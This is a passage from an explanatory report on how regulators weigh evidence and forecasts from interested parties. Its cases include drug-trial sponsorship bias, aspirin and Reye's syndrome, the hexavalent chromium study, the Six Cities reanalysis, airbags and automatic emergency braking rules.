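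### What the research on sponsorship found

The best-known evidence on company funding comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, including Bero. It was published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Its literature search ended in 2015, and the 2017 edition is still current.

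The reviewers reported their results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored studies had results favourable to the product as often as other studies did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
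| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The confidence interval for harms, which matter most to a safety regulator, is so wide that it is consistent with a large bias in either direction.

The reviewers did not find that sponsored studies used worse methods. Sponsored studies were no more likely to have problems with how researchers assigned patients to groups, how many patients they lost track of or whether they reported outcomes selectively. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard tools for judging risk of bias could not explain the difference. Some researchers infer that funding should itself count as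 a source of bias, which chemical regulators have debated at length.

The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. For example, companies might sponsor trials of better drugs, in which case favourable results would be accurate. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,725 trials this way and found no clear overall difference. Commercially funded trials reported slightly larger benefits, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

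Nejstgaard and colleagues then separated studies of who had paid for a trial from studies of whether the funder was likely to have influenced it. Payment alone made no clear difference. Trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by 12 percent on average, with a plausible range of 3 to 21 percent. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but it rests on only eight studies and they asked for confirmation. A larger project that includes the same researchers has assembled data on 4,936 trials. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* reports a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of these trials, which suggests that commercial funding is associated with an exaggeration of around 10 percent.

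People who quote only the Cochrane figures tend to overstate the case against industry funding itself. Company control over the research looks like a stronger reason for doubt, which supports asking researchers whether the sponsor could alter or block their work.

### What a check of methods misses

Oostrom's study helps explain how a set of well-run trials can still mislead. She compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's drug, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across her sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved.

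That figure may not apply to other medicines, because the result came mainly from antidepressants. The comparison also included trials in which a rival company had an interest in the opposite outcome. When Oostrom limited the comparison to pairs of drugs that had at least one unsponsored trial, the effect was 39 percent.

She tested two explanations. Recorded differences in design, such as dose, trial length and how ill the patients were, accounted for only about 4 percent of the effect, although she couldn't rule out differences that nobody had recorded. Missing trials mattered much more. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 percent had results in her data. She calculated that the missing trials could explain from half to nine-tenths of the sponsorship effect, depending on what one assumes about them. The margins of error are large, but the effect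 was also smaller after the journals began to require registration, as one would expect if missing trials were responsible.

The Effexor trials were all double-blind and randomised, so a reviewer who graded them one at a time might pass every one and still end up with an inflated view of the drug. The regulator can judge whether each study is sound by checking its methods, but it also needs to know which studies the company left out. It can ask for a list of every trial the company started and compare the list with the registry.

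The choice of comparison can mislead too. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can leave open whether the drug is better than a competitor's, so the regulator has to ask why the company chose that comparison.

Officials need to check the written conclusions of a company's study against its numbers, not just read the abstract. In the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others. Cochrane has also examined systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts were about twice as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions, although the limited evidence on their results showed no difference.

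The FDA is better placed than a doctor who relies on journals because it sees many trials that companies never publish. The researchers who compiled Oostrom's data found some of these trials by searching FDA reports. The FDA's files may therefore be less biased than the published literature. Most other safety regulators have no equivalent files and may see little beyond what a company chooses to publish or submit.

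### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare disease that damages the brain and liver, usually in a child who seems to be recovering from flu or chickenpox. In the 1980s it killed 20 to 30 percent of the children who got it. Aspirin was a common treatment for fever and had been on sale for decades, so its makers did not need new approval to keep selling it. When researchers began to suspect that aspirin contributed to the disease, the FDA had far less leverage than it would have had over a new drug.

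The first evidence linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome came from small case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. In *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use*, published in 1980, all seven patients had taken salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin, compared with eight of the 16 children without the syndrome. The patients had also taken larger doses. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings about the Association between Aspirin Use*, count three such studies between 1980 and 1982, including one from Michigan that found the same link.

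In June 1982 Richard Schweiker, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, accepted that the link was strong enough to justify warning doctors and parents. HHS announced that it would require a warning label. Aspirin manufacturers and some well-known paediatricians opposed the label. *Aspirin Warning*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme from the time, summarised their argument that the studies were flawed and that a label would undermine public confidence in aspirin.

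The objection to the studies had some merit. Seven patients is a very small number. Parents of a child in intensive care may remember the medicines they gave better than parents of a child with an ordinary cold. Sicker children may also get more aspirin, which would produce a link even if aspirin were harmless. The 1980 study partly addressed this problem by comparing only children with fevers, and the difference remained.

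But the manufacturers' conclusion depended on a policy judgement as well as on the flaws in the data. They had to assume that uncertain evidence wasn't enough to justify a warning label. A mistaken label would have reduced the companies' sales somewhat and led parents to use another treatment for fever or none, while a mistaken delay would have led to children's deaths. The manufacturers bore most of the harm from a mistaken label and none from a mistaken delay, so their view of how much proof to demand deserved less weight than their criticism of the data.

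HHS withdrew the proposal in November 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *New Study Strongly Links Aspirin, Reye's Syndrome* connects the withdrawal with an industry campaign. Other critics blamed Jim Tozzi, an official at the White House budget office, which was reviewing the rule. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2011), a group that Tozzi has helped lead, disputes this with a list of dates. HHS sent the rule to the budget office on 20 September, the American Academy of Pediatrics asked for a delay on 8 November, and Schweiker withdrew the rule ten days later. The dates are evidence against the claim that Tozzi held the rule for years. They don't show why Schweiker changed his mind, and he may have given real weight to the Academy, which didn't sell aspirin.

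The government then ran its own study. Early results came out in January 1985 and compared 29 children who had Reye's syndrome with 143 sick children who did not. Ninety-six percent of the children with Reye's had taken aspirin, compared with 45 percent of the others. Because only one child with Reye's had not taken aspirin, the exact size of the risk was uncertain, but the difference was hard to attribute to chance. An HHS spokesman still thought the study had too few cases to justify more than a warning to parents.

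HHS relied on voluntary labels at first, and the aspirin industry kept objecting. The Committee for the Care of Children, which the industry had originally funded, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), warned of the harm from "precipitous warnings". The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in September an industry representative accused the government's researchers of misrepresenting their latest findings.

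The manufacturers agreed in principle to a mandatory label in November 1985, and it took effect in June 1986. The final report of the government's study appeared in 1987 and largely settled the scientific question. According to a Los Angeles Times article that year, five major government studies had by then shown the link, each more clearly than the last.

None of the FDA's usual methods would have helped much in 1982. Health departments and universities had produced the important data, so there was no company trial to audit. The manufacturers only had to persuade officials to wait, since they could keep selling aspirin in the meantime without showing that it was safe for children with flu.

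The FDA had another option, a temporary rule, but considered it only in 1985. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, the label rule began as a compromise between two senators and the manufacturers. It would lapse on a set date unless the FDA adopted it again through the usual procedure. A similar rule in 1982 would have warned parents while the study went ahead and given the manufacturers a reason to want it finished quickly.

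### What the delay cost

Public Citizen, the consumer group that had petitioned for the label, counted more than 610 children with Reye's syndrome from the beginning of 1982 to about 1985, of whom 175 died. It called the deaths preventable because almost all the children had taken aspirin. This is an advocate's count of reported cases, not an estimate of how many children an earlier label would have saved.

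The true number could be higher because doctors didn't report every case. *Statement by Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D.* (Wolfe, February 1982) cited an internal government memo that estimated 600 to 1,200 cases and 120 to 360 deaths a year. At that rate, 480 to 1,440 people would have died in the four years between the announcement and the mandatory label. This assumes the disease stayed equally common, but the reported figures suggest it was already declining. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) found that reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Public Citizen's count averages about 200 a year in between, so a large part of the decline came before the label.

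News coverage and advice from doctors probably explain a good part of that early decline. Citeline's *Reye's Syndrome Warning on Aspirin Labels Would Be "Prudent"* describes an FDA survey of 1,155 parents in which 53 percent already knew that children with flu or chickenpox shouldn't take aspirin. A label in 1982 could have saved only children whose parents hadn't heard the warning elsewhere and would have read and followed it on the bottle. Nearly half the parents didn't know about the risk, so the delay very likely led to deaths, but the available figures aren't enough to establish how many.

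## Judging industry-funded studies in a disputed science: chemicals

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until its manufacturer produces good trials, but regulators of industrial chemicals more often have to work with whatever studies exist. For a chemical that has been on sale for decades, these may include surveys of factory workers, experiments on rats and tests on cells, some paid for by manufacturers and some by governments. The results often conflict, so the regulator has to decide how much weight to give each study and whether it matters who paid for it.

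### How regulators combine conflicting studies

Reviewers usually begin by searching for every relevant study, then judge each one's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct may have pushed the result away from the truth. If the studies are similar enough, reviewers can average the results, giving more weight to larger studies because chance affects them less. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias the studies share. If ten studies all understate a risk, their average will understate it too, and its narrower margin of error will make the wrong answer look more certain.

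The evidence on a chemical is often too mixed to average. Reviewers must then use judgement to weigh human, animal and laboratory studies against one another, and competent reviewers can reach very different conclusions. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*, describe four official assessments of PFOA, a chemical long used to make non-stick coatings. A Dutch institute set a guidance level of 89 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum, EPA chose 30, the European Food Safety Authority 9 and a German agency 2. The two higher figures came from animal studies and the two lower from studies of people. A later Dutch analysis found that the agencies had not properly documented why they preferred one kind of evidence to the other.

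Agencies can also disagree about a single kind of evidence. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while EPA and two European agencies did not. Chartres and colleagues, who include IARC's invited specialist Christopher Portier, trace much of the disagreement to the animal experiments. A pairwise test compares the animals at one dose with undosed animals, while a trend test measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Under EPA's own guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to rule out chance, but EPA and the European Food Safety Authority discounted some positive trend tests partly because the pairwise comparisons were not significant. A reviewer who requires significant results on both tests will raise fewer false alarms but miss more carcinogens.

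Bodine (2025) argues in *"Best available science" and agency decision-making* that regulatory decisions about risk are often judgement calls or even policy choices, affected by the preferences of whoever weighs the evidence. A company that wants a reassuring verdict can therefore argue for the stricter statistical test without falsifying anything, and its argument may be respectable.

### Where a funder can influence the evidence

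A company that pays for research can influence it from the start by choosing which questions to pursue. *The Devil they Knew* examines internal documents from makers of PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. In 1978 DuPont's occupational physician noted "unusually high" liver enzyme results, dismissed them as clinically insignificant without enough data to support that conclusion, and did not investigate further.

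The choice of comparison also matters, because a study that compares heavily exposed workers with moderately exposed ones may find little difference even if the chemical is harming both groups. A company may also publish some results and withhold others. An industry laboratory found in 1970 that PFOA was "highly toxic when inhaled", but the finding stayed private. A study that 3M funded in 1996 found no clinical liver damage in exposed men, and the companies published results of this kind.

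Finally, a financial stake can affect how people interpret the results. If a small study finds no significant increase in cancer, the chemical might be safe or the study might have been too small to detect an increase, and a manufacturer will naturally favour the first explanation.

### What section 26(h) tells EPA to consider

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US statute on industrial chemicals, has a list of things for EPA to consider when it judges scientific information. The list is in section 26(h), which the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* numbers as section 2625(h). It applies when EPA requires tests, reviews a new chemical, or evaluates and restricts an existing one. EPA must act consistently with the "best available science" and consider, as applicable:

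- whether the methods that produced the information are reasonable for its intended use;
- how relevant the information is to the decision;
- how clearly and completely the researchers documented their data, assumptions, methods, quality checks and analyses;
- how well they evaluated and described variability and uncertainty;
- how far anyone has independently verified or peer-reviewed the work.

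The list does not include funding. Section 26(i) adds that EPA must base its decisions on "the weight of the scientific evidence", but does not define the phrase. Section 26(e) requires EPA and HHS staff who carry out the Act to declare each year any known financial interest in a company that the Act covers, such as shares in a chemical manufacturer. Nothing in section 26 requires a manufacturer to disclose that it paid for a study that EPA is reviewing.

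The factors Congress listed probably leave EPA some room to consider funding. Under them, EPA could look for more independent verification when a study's sponsor has a financial stake, or give less weight to a company report that omits data. Discounting a study for its funding alone would be harder to defend.

A bill described in the Office of Senator Lankford's *BEST Act one pager* would add the same five factors, which do not include funding, to the Administrative Procedure Act. They would then apply to every agency that bases a rule on science.

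### The hexavalent chromium study

The chromium industry's dispute with OSHA shows how much can depend on what a company submits. Hexavalent chromium, which manufacturers use in plating, pigments and alloys, causes lung cancer, but OSHA's limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air dated from a 1943 recommendation for preventing holes in workers' noses. In 1993, Public Citizen and a union asked OSHA to lower the limit to 0.25 micrograms. After two lawsuits, a court ordered OSHA to issue a new rule by early 2006.

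By then the argument was mostly about low exposures, because much of the evidence came from older, dirtier plants. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) reports that the industry then commissioned a consulting firm, ENVIRON, to study workers at two American and two German plants with modern, cleaner processes. ENVIRON wrote in its proposal that earlier studies had been too small and that combining the plants was crucial to get enough statistical power.

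ENVIRON delivered its final report in September 2002. Lung cancer deaths across the four plants were 66 percent above expected when the researchers used national death rates for the German workers. When they used German state rates, the excess was 37 percent and could have been due to chance. Comparing workers with different exposures gave a more worrying result. The table gives the odds of dying of lung cancer relative to the least exposed group, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Its right-hand column comes from a later paper on the German plants alone.

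| Average exposure (micrograms per cubic metre) | Four-plant report, 2002 | German paper, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| 1.2 to 5.8 | 4.9 (1.5 to 16.0) | Part of the comparison group |
| 5.8 and above | 20.2 (6.2 to 65.4) | 6.9 (2.6 to 18.2) |

The intervals are wide. Michaels and colleagues also had to convert the exposure figures into these units, and they used the industry's own conversion factor for the urine measurements. Still, the middle row covers exposures only slightly above the 1-microgram limit that OSHA proposed in October 2004.

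In that proposal, OSHA asked for updated results from one of the American plants and for any other data on workers with low exposure. The four-plant report, by then two years old, contained both. During 11 days of hearings, industry witnesses repeatedly criticised OSHA for relying on data from heavily exposed workers. Michaels and colleagues searched the transcript and found no mention of the new evidence.

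A few weeks before the comment period closed in April 2005, the ENVIRON researchers published a paper on the two American plants alone. They reported no increase in lung cancer, but the study included only three lung cancer deaths, and they had followed fewer than half the workers for 20 years, about the minimum for detecting an occupational cancer. Three deaths are weak evidence because, allowing for chance, they are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Three trade associations cited the paper anyway, and one warned that it would be "arbitrary and capricious" for OSHA to ignore it.

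OSHA finally received the full report in June 2005, from the industry's opponents. Michaels and colleagues had found it through the bankruptcy proceedings of the foundation that managed the study. In October the researchers sent OSHA their German paper, which a journal had just accepted. As the table shows, it merged the low and middle exposure groups. Workers in the middle group then became part of the standard for measuring everyone's risk, so any excess among them could no longer appear. Merging would also tend to make the highest group look less bad, because the comparison group now included people at greater risk. (Some of the drop from 20.2 to 6.9 may instead come from leaving out the American workers.)

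The researchers replied in the journal that another journal had rejected the German part, and that the American plants had measured chromium in air while the German plants had measured it in urine. Different measurements do make results harder to combine, but the researchers had planned a combined study and had praised its greater statistical power in their final report.

*Shiny Science* (Frazer, 2006) reports a different defence from the industry's lawyer, Kate McMahon-Lohrer. She called the accusations false and misleading because OSHA did receive the study, from Public Citizen, and, according to her, said in the final rule that it had considered the study without changing its conclusions about risk. She had also told USA Today that OSHA wouldn't have accepted the research before a journal published it. Michaels replied that agencies want all relevant data and know how to allow for a lack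 of peer review.

McMahon-Lohrer's first argument doesn't excuse the industry, since OSHA got the report from the industry's opponents after the deadline for evidence. But it is relevant to how much harm the delay caused. OSHA's final limit was 5 micrograms, five times what it had proposed, and the agency said this was the lowest limit that was technologically and economically feasible. Earlier disclosure might therefore not have changed the limit.

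The critics had interests as well. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had sued to get the rule. But readers don't have to take his word, because he and his co-authors gave OSHA the protocol and the report, which anyone can compare with the published papers.

### Whether to count the funder as a risk of bias

Reviewers disagree about whether the chromium makers' funding should itself have counted against the American paper. The fullest debate on this kind of question took place within Cochrane, over its standard tool for rating drug trials. According to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*, Cochrane let reviewers include sponsorship in their risk-of-bias ratings in its 2008 handbook, but told them not to in the 2011 edition.

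Bero argued in 2013 that the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool should include funding as a standard item. She reasoned that bias means a systematic departure from the truth, and that there is good evidence that sponsored studies depart systematically in the sponsor's favour. The tool's other items, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, don't capture that effect. Her opponents seemed to assume that reviewers could identify and measure every way money affects a result. She also pointed out that if industry paid for every study, reviewers can't compare results between funders, though the studies may still be biased.

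Jonathan Sterne, a statistician, disagreed in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013). He accepted that conflicts of interest were a huge problem in medical research. But drug companies employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and he saw little evidence that their trials had worse methods or more fraud. He attributed the problem mainly to unreported outcomes, unpublished studies and badly chosen comparisons. He thought it made little sense to mark down a sound trial because its sponsor had hidden another one. The sound trial's result is still correct, but an average that leaves out the hidden trial is biased.

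Sterne used the painkiller Vioxx as an example. In a large trial sponsored by its maker, Merck, patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. The published report suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The journal disclosed that 11 of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck and that the other two were its employees. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne argued that the danger had been visible in the results all along. Doctors already knew who had funded the trial, and they could have seen the danger by asking why Merck chose that comparison and whether the explanation was plausible.

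A separate score for funding can also count one fault twice. Reviewers might mark a company's study down for short follow-up, then mark it down again for its funding because companies tend to run short studies. Bero would presumably reply that risks of bias often overlap, and that reviewers already accept this for other items.

Bero and Sterne disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sterne wanted every Cochrane review to display conflicts of interest and to treat heavy company funding as a reason to search hard for missing results. He recommended searching trial registries, protocols and regulators' files. A study of factory workers may have none of these, which makes Bero's case stronger for chemicals than for drugs.

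The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment's *Scientific Integrity* (2025) urges EPA to adopt Bero's approach, and notes that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have advised EPA more than once to consider funding when judging studies. The programme stresses that this would not exclude any study. Researchers there developed the Navigation Guide, a method for reviewing evidence on environmental hazards that follows this principle. Reviewers rate each study on several possible sources of bias, including whether the funder or the authors had a financial interest in the result. A company's study gets a worse rating on that item but stays in the review. The reviewers then decide whether the problems across all the studies are serious enough to lower their confidence in the overall finding.

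Other reviewers use a blunter rule. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a published plan for a review of drug trials, rates a trial at high risk of "for-profit bias" if industry sponsored it or if any author has an industry affiliation. That rule treats a trial controlled entirely by a company the same as one in which a single researcher had a minor tie, although the research on drug trials suggests that control matters more than payment.

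### Rating the chromium paper both ways

The paper on the two American plants shows what a funding item adds. The ratings below are illustrative. They assume a reviewer in spring 2005 who had only the published paper and knew who had commissioned it.

| Possible source of bias | Rating without a funding item | Rating with a funding item |
|---|---|---|
| Length of follow-up | High risk: under half the workers had 20 years | High risk |
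| Exposure | High risk: the researchers collected data but reported none | High risk |
| Selective reporting | Unclear: the paper alone can't settle it | Unclear |
| Funding | Not rated | High risk: chromium makers paid |

Both reviewers would give the paper little weight, and even less because there were so few deaths. The funding item makes almost no difference here, as Sterne would expect.

If the researchers had followed every worker for 30 years and reported the exposures, the first reviewer would have only an "unclear" rating to worry about and might trust the paper. The second would still have a warning, and might ask the industry whether it had studied any other plants. The warning alone couldn't show that anything was wrong, but the protocol did, because it showed that the researchers had planned to report four plants together. With the protocol, the first reviewer would change "unclear"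 to "high risk" and no longer need the funding item. Sterne's 2013 talk included a draft question for this problem, about whether researchers had picked a result from among several subgroups.

The unpublished four-plant report is a harder test for Bero's approach. The same companies paid for it, so under a mechanical rule it would get the same mark for funding. Yet it found a danger the companies had every reason to hope was absent, which makes it close to a statement against interest. A reviewer who scores funding should also record which result the funder would have wanted, and discount only results that match it.

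### The Six Cities reanalysis

Companies also ask for other people's data, sometimes with good reason. While the chromium makers' report stayed private, their consultants obtained the raw data from a government-funded study of more than 2,300 chromium workers in Baltimore through a freedom of information request. They reanalysed the data and challenged the study's conclusions, but OSHA rejected most of their criticisms.

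The best-known demand of this kind concerned air pollution. In 1993 Harvard researchers compared death rates among adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they reported that the rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and their allies in Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish their records.

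Harvard instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation that EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. The institute chose a team of outside scientists led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. They checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculations, and then tried other methods and possible explanations. In their 2000 report, the team upheld the main findings of both studies, with estimates very close to the originals. But they also found that the risk was greater among people with less education, and that in the Cancer Society data sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths as well.

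Reanalysis can't fix everything, since six cities still provide only six levels of pollution to compare. But it addressed the charge that the researchers had made errors or chosen a convenient method, and did so without publishing anyone's medical history. Joint funding also helped, because neither side could easily say the other had bought the result.

The demands continued regardless. Years later the Coalition for Regulatory Innovation, which campaigns to change the regulatory process, complained in a paper that EPA had still not released the data from the two studies. It had a fair reason to care, because two Republican legislators, whom it cited, had claimed that the studies were the basis for 85 percent of the $2 trillion in benefits that EPA expected from the Clean Air Act. The paper does not mention the reanalysis.

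### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

In January 2021 EPA issued a rule that gave preference to studies whose data were publicly available. A court struck the rule down within weeks, but President Trump revived the idea in a broader form in May 2025 with an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order requires agencies to publish the data and models behind science that will have a substantial effect on important policies. It makes exceptions where the law prohibits publication and for policies that protect personal and confidential business information. The White House science office issued guidance that June, and agencies drew up plans to comply.

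The order also lists nine features of good science, the last of which is being "without conflicts of interest", but it has no rule for how much to discount a study that has such conflicts. Taken literally, the phrase would disqualify most of the research that companies submit about their own products. EPA still uses company data to review new chemicals and pesticides, so it evidently does not read the phrase literally.

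If agencies read the order as a reason to give less weight to studies whose data must stay private, studies of people will suffer most, because medical records are confidential. A company that tests its chemical on rats has no patients to protect and can release all its data. Agencies could avoid putting human studies at a disadvantage by accepting an independent reanalysis like Krewski's in place of publishing the data.

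The order's publication requirement covers only information that an agency produces or uses, so it would not have helped OSHA in 2004, when the chromium makers had a report that the agency didn't know about. To address that problem, Michaels and colleagues proposed making everyone in a rulemaking certify that they have submitted all their relevant data, published or not. A company could still sign a false certificate, but lying to the government is riskier than keeping quiet.

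## Testing predictions of cost and technical impossibility: automobiles and vinyl chloride

The chromium makers' opponents could check the published papers against an unpublished report, but there is no such document to check a forecast against. If a carmaker says that no affordable brake system will meet a standard five years from now, a regulator has to look at how the carmaker arrived at that prediction and how similar predictions turned out.

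Cost forecasts can be too high without anyone exaggerating. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, point out that a company asked about a proposed rule may just price equipment already on the market. It has little reason to pay engineers to look for a cheaper method when the rule may change or never take effect. Regulators therefore can't tell how far off an estimate is just from knowing that the company has a motive to exaggerate.

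### How to test a forecast

The regulator should start by splitting the forecast into its assumptions. Suppose carmakers predict that a rule will cost $3 billion a year. They might be assuming 15 million new vehicles a year, 80 percent of which need new parts at $250 per vehicle. The regulator can check the number of vehicles against sales records and the share that need parts against current models. If only 30 percent of vehicles need the parts, and the parts cost $150 per vehicle, the rule will cost $675 million a year, and the two errors will have made the forecast more than four times too high.

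Regulators also need to work out what a company means when it says "We can't do this." It could mean that no known method works, that a method costs too much, that the deadline is too early, or that a method works in most vehicles but not reliably in all of them. More time would solve a problem with the deadline but might not lower the cost.

Next, the regulator should ask for the test results, suppliers' quotes, and assumed production volume behind the prediction, and ask what the company tried before it concluded that it couldn't comply. A company that has tried and failed will usually have records of the failure.

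The regulator can then compare the forecast with what suppliers and complying companies say. Suppliers know what the equipment costs, but they profit if the rule passes, so they have a reason to give low estimates. Harrington and colleagues note that military contractors and builders of public works, who want projects to go ahead, are notorious for underestimating costs. A company that already complies may also want to burden its rivals. DuPont, for example, held patents on several possible substitutes for CFC refrigerants when governments were deciding whether to phase them out. But the regulator can buy a complying company's product and test it.

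Finally, the regulator can correct the forecast using the record of similar ones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a trade association predicts that a rule will cost $600 million a year. The regulator finds nine earlier rules of the same kind for which the association made a forecast and someone later measured the cost. For each rule, it divides the actual cost by the predicted cost and puts the results in order:

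0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.7

The median, the value in the middle, is 0.5.

| Ratio used | Corrected cost |
|---|---|
| Median (0.5) | $300 million |
| Mean (0.63) | $380 million |
| Middle five forecasts (0.3 to 0.8) | $180 million to $480 million |
| All nine forecasts (0.15 to 1.7) | $90 million to $1.02 billion |

The median is a reasonable single guess. The mean, which is higher because one rule cost far more than the association had predicted, is suited to weighing expected costs against expected benefits.

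The spread matters as much as either figure. If the rule's benefits are worth $400 million a year, the rule looks worthwhile at the median and only just worthwhile at the mean. But an error as large as those in three of the nine earlier cases would push the cost above the benefits. A regulator that reported only "$300 million" would hide that risk.

The regulator would calculate this correction in the same way for an environmental group or its own economists, using their records, and might have to raise a forecast. The correction is therefore not a penalty for having a stake. The regulator should avoid correcting the same error twice. If it has already replaced the association's parts prices with suppliers' quotes, the old ratios no longer apply to the new total. The association can also cancel out the correction by doubling its numbers if it learns that the regulator always halves them.

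The method requires a record of similar forecasts, and some witnesses, including investors who predict the effects of AI laws, have almost no such record. It also can't turn a claim of impossibility into a number.

### Airbags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards. In 1969 it proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. Carmakers could meet such a standard with airbags or with automatic seatbelts that wrap around the occupant as the door closes.

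Carmakers opposed airbags for more than a decade as expensive, unproven and possibly dangerous. They couldn't easily call airbags impossible, because General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. The government required passive restraints, such as airbags, then suspended the requirement, and in 1977 reinstated it starting with the 1982 model year. At the time, NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

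In October 1981, with a new administration in office and the car industry in a slump, NHTSA withdrew the rule. Its main argument was based on the design that carmakers themselves had chosen. In 1977 the agency had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts and leave them off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer count on the rule to save many lives, and that complying would cost about $1 billion.

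State Farm, a car insurer, sued. It also had a financial stake, since insurers pay for injuries. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also thought that it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because a belt that fastens itself stays fastened unless someone undoes it. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost. It sent the decision back to NHTSA, and in 1984 the government issued a new rule, phased in over four years from September 1986. Congress later required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

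Supporters of a rule can also overestimate its benefits. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, including 2,790 in 2017, far fewer per year than the 12,000 forecast in 1977. The comparison is rough, because the forecast also covered automatic belts and because many more people now wear ordinary seatbelts, which leaves fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

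Predictions of cost are harder to judge. In 1984 the government expected airbags for both front seats to add $320 to the price of a car, and possibly much more if carmakers produced only a few. Carmakers later fitted them to millions of cars a year and redesigned them more than once, so the later price isn't a fair test of a forecast for the early, low-volume version. Still, the evidence goes against predictions that airbags would be unaffordable. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in its US-built cars by 1990 and used them in its advertising.

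The carmakers were right to warn in the 1970s that an inflating airbag could badly hurt a child close to it. NHTSA's crash test called for an airbag that could protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at 30 miles per hour, which required a fast, powerful bag. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags in low-speed crashes. Many were children, and others were small adults sitting close to the steering wheel. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags from 1997 and in 2000 issued a rule adding tests with dummies the size of children and small women.

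Airbags saved far more people than they killed, so the industry's warning that they could kill justified changing their design but not abandoning them. Engineers could have tested the warning with child-sized dummies long before the rule took effect. An agency that had stopped believing the industry about costs still needed to examine this safety claim separately.

### The 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking

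Carmakers and NHTSA are now having a similar argument about how well automatic emergency braking must work. These systems use cameras and radar to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit them to nearly all their US vehicles, and by the end of 2023 they had fitted them to at least 95 percent.

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. In track tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour) and avoid pedestrians, including in the dark. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, gives NHTSA's estimates that the rule would cost $354 million a year, save at least 360 lives and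 prevent at least 24,000 injuries. With US sales of around 16 million vehicles a year, the cost is a little over $20 a vehicle, which is plausible only if most cars already have nearly all the hardware they need.

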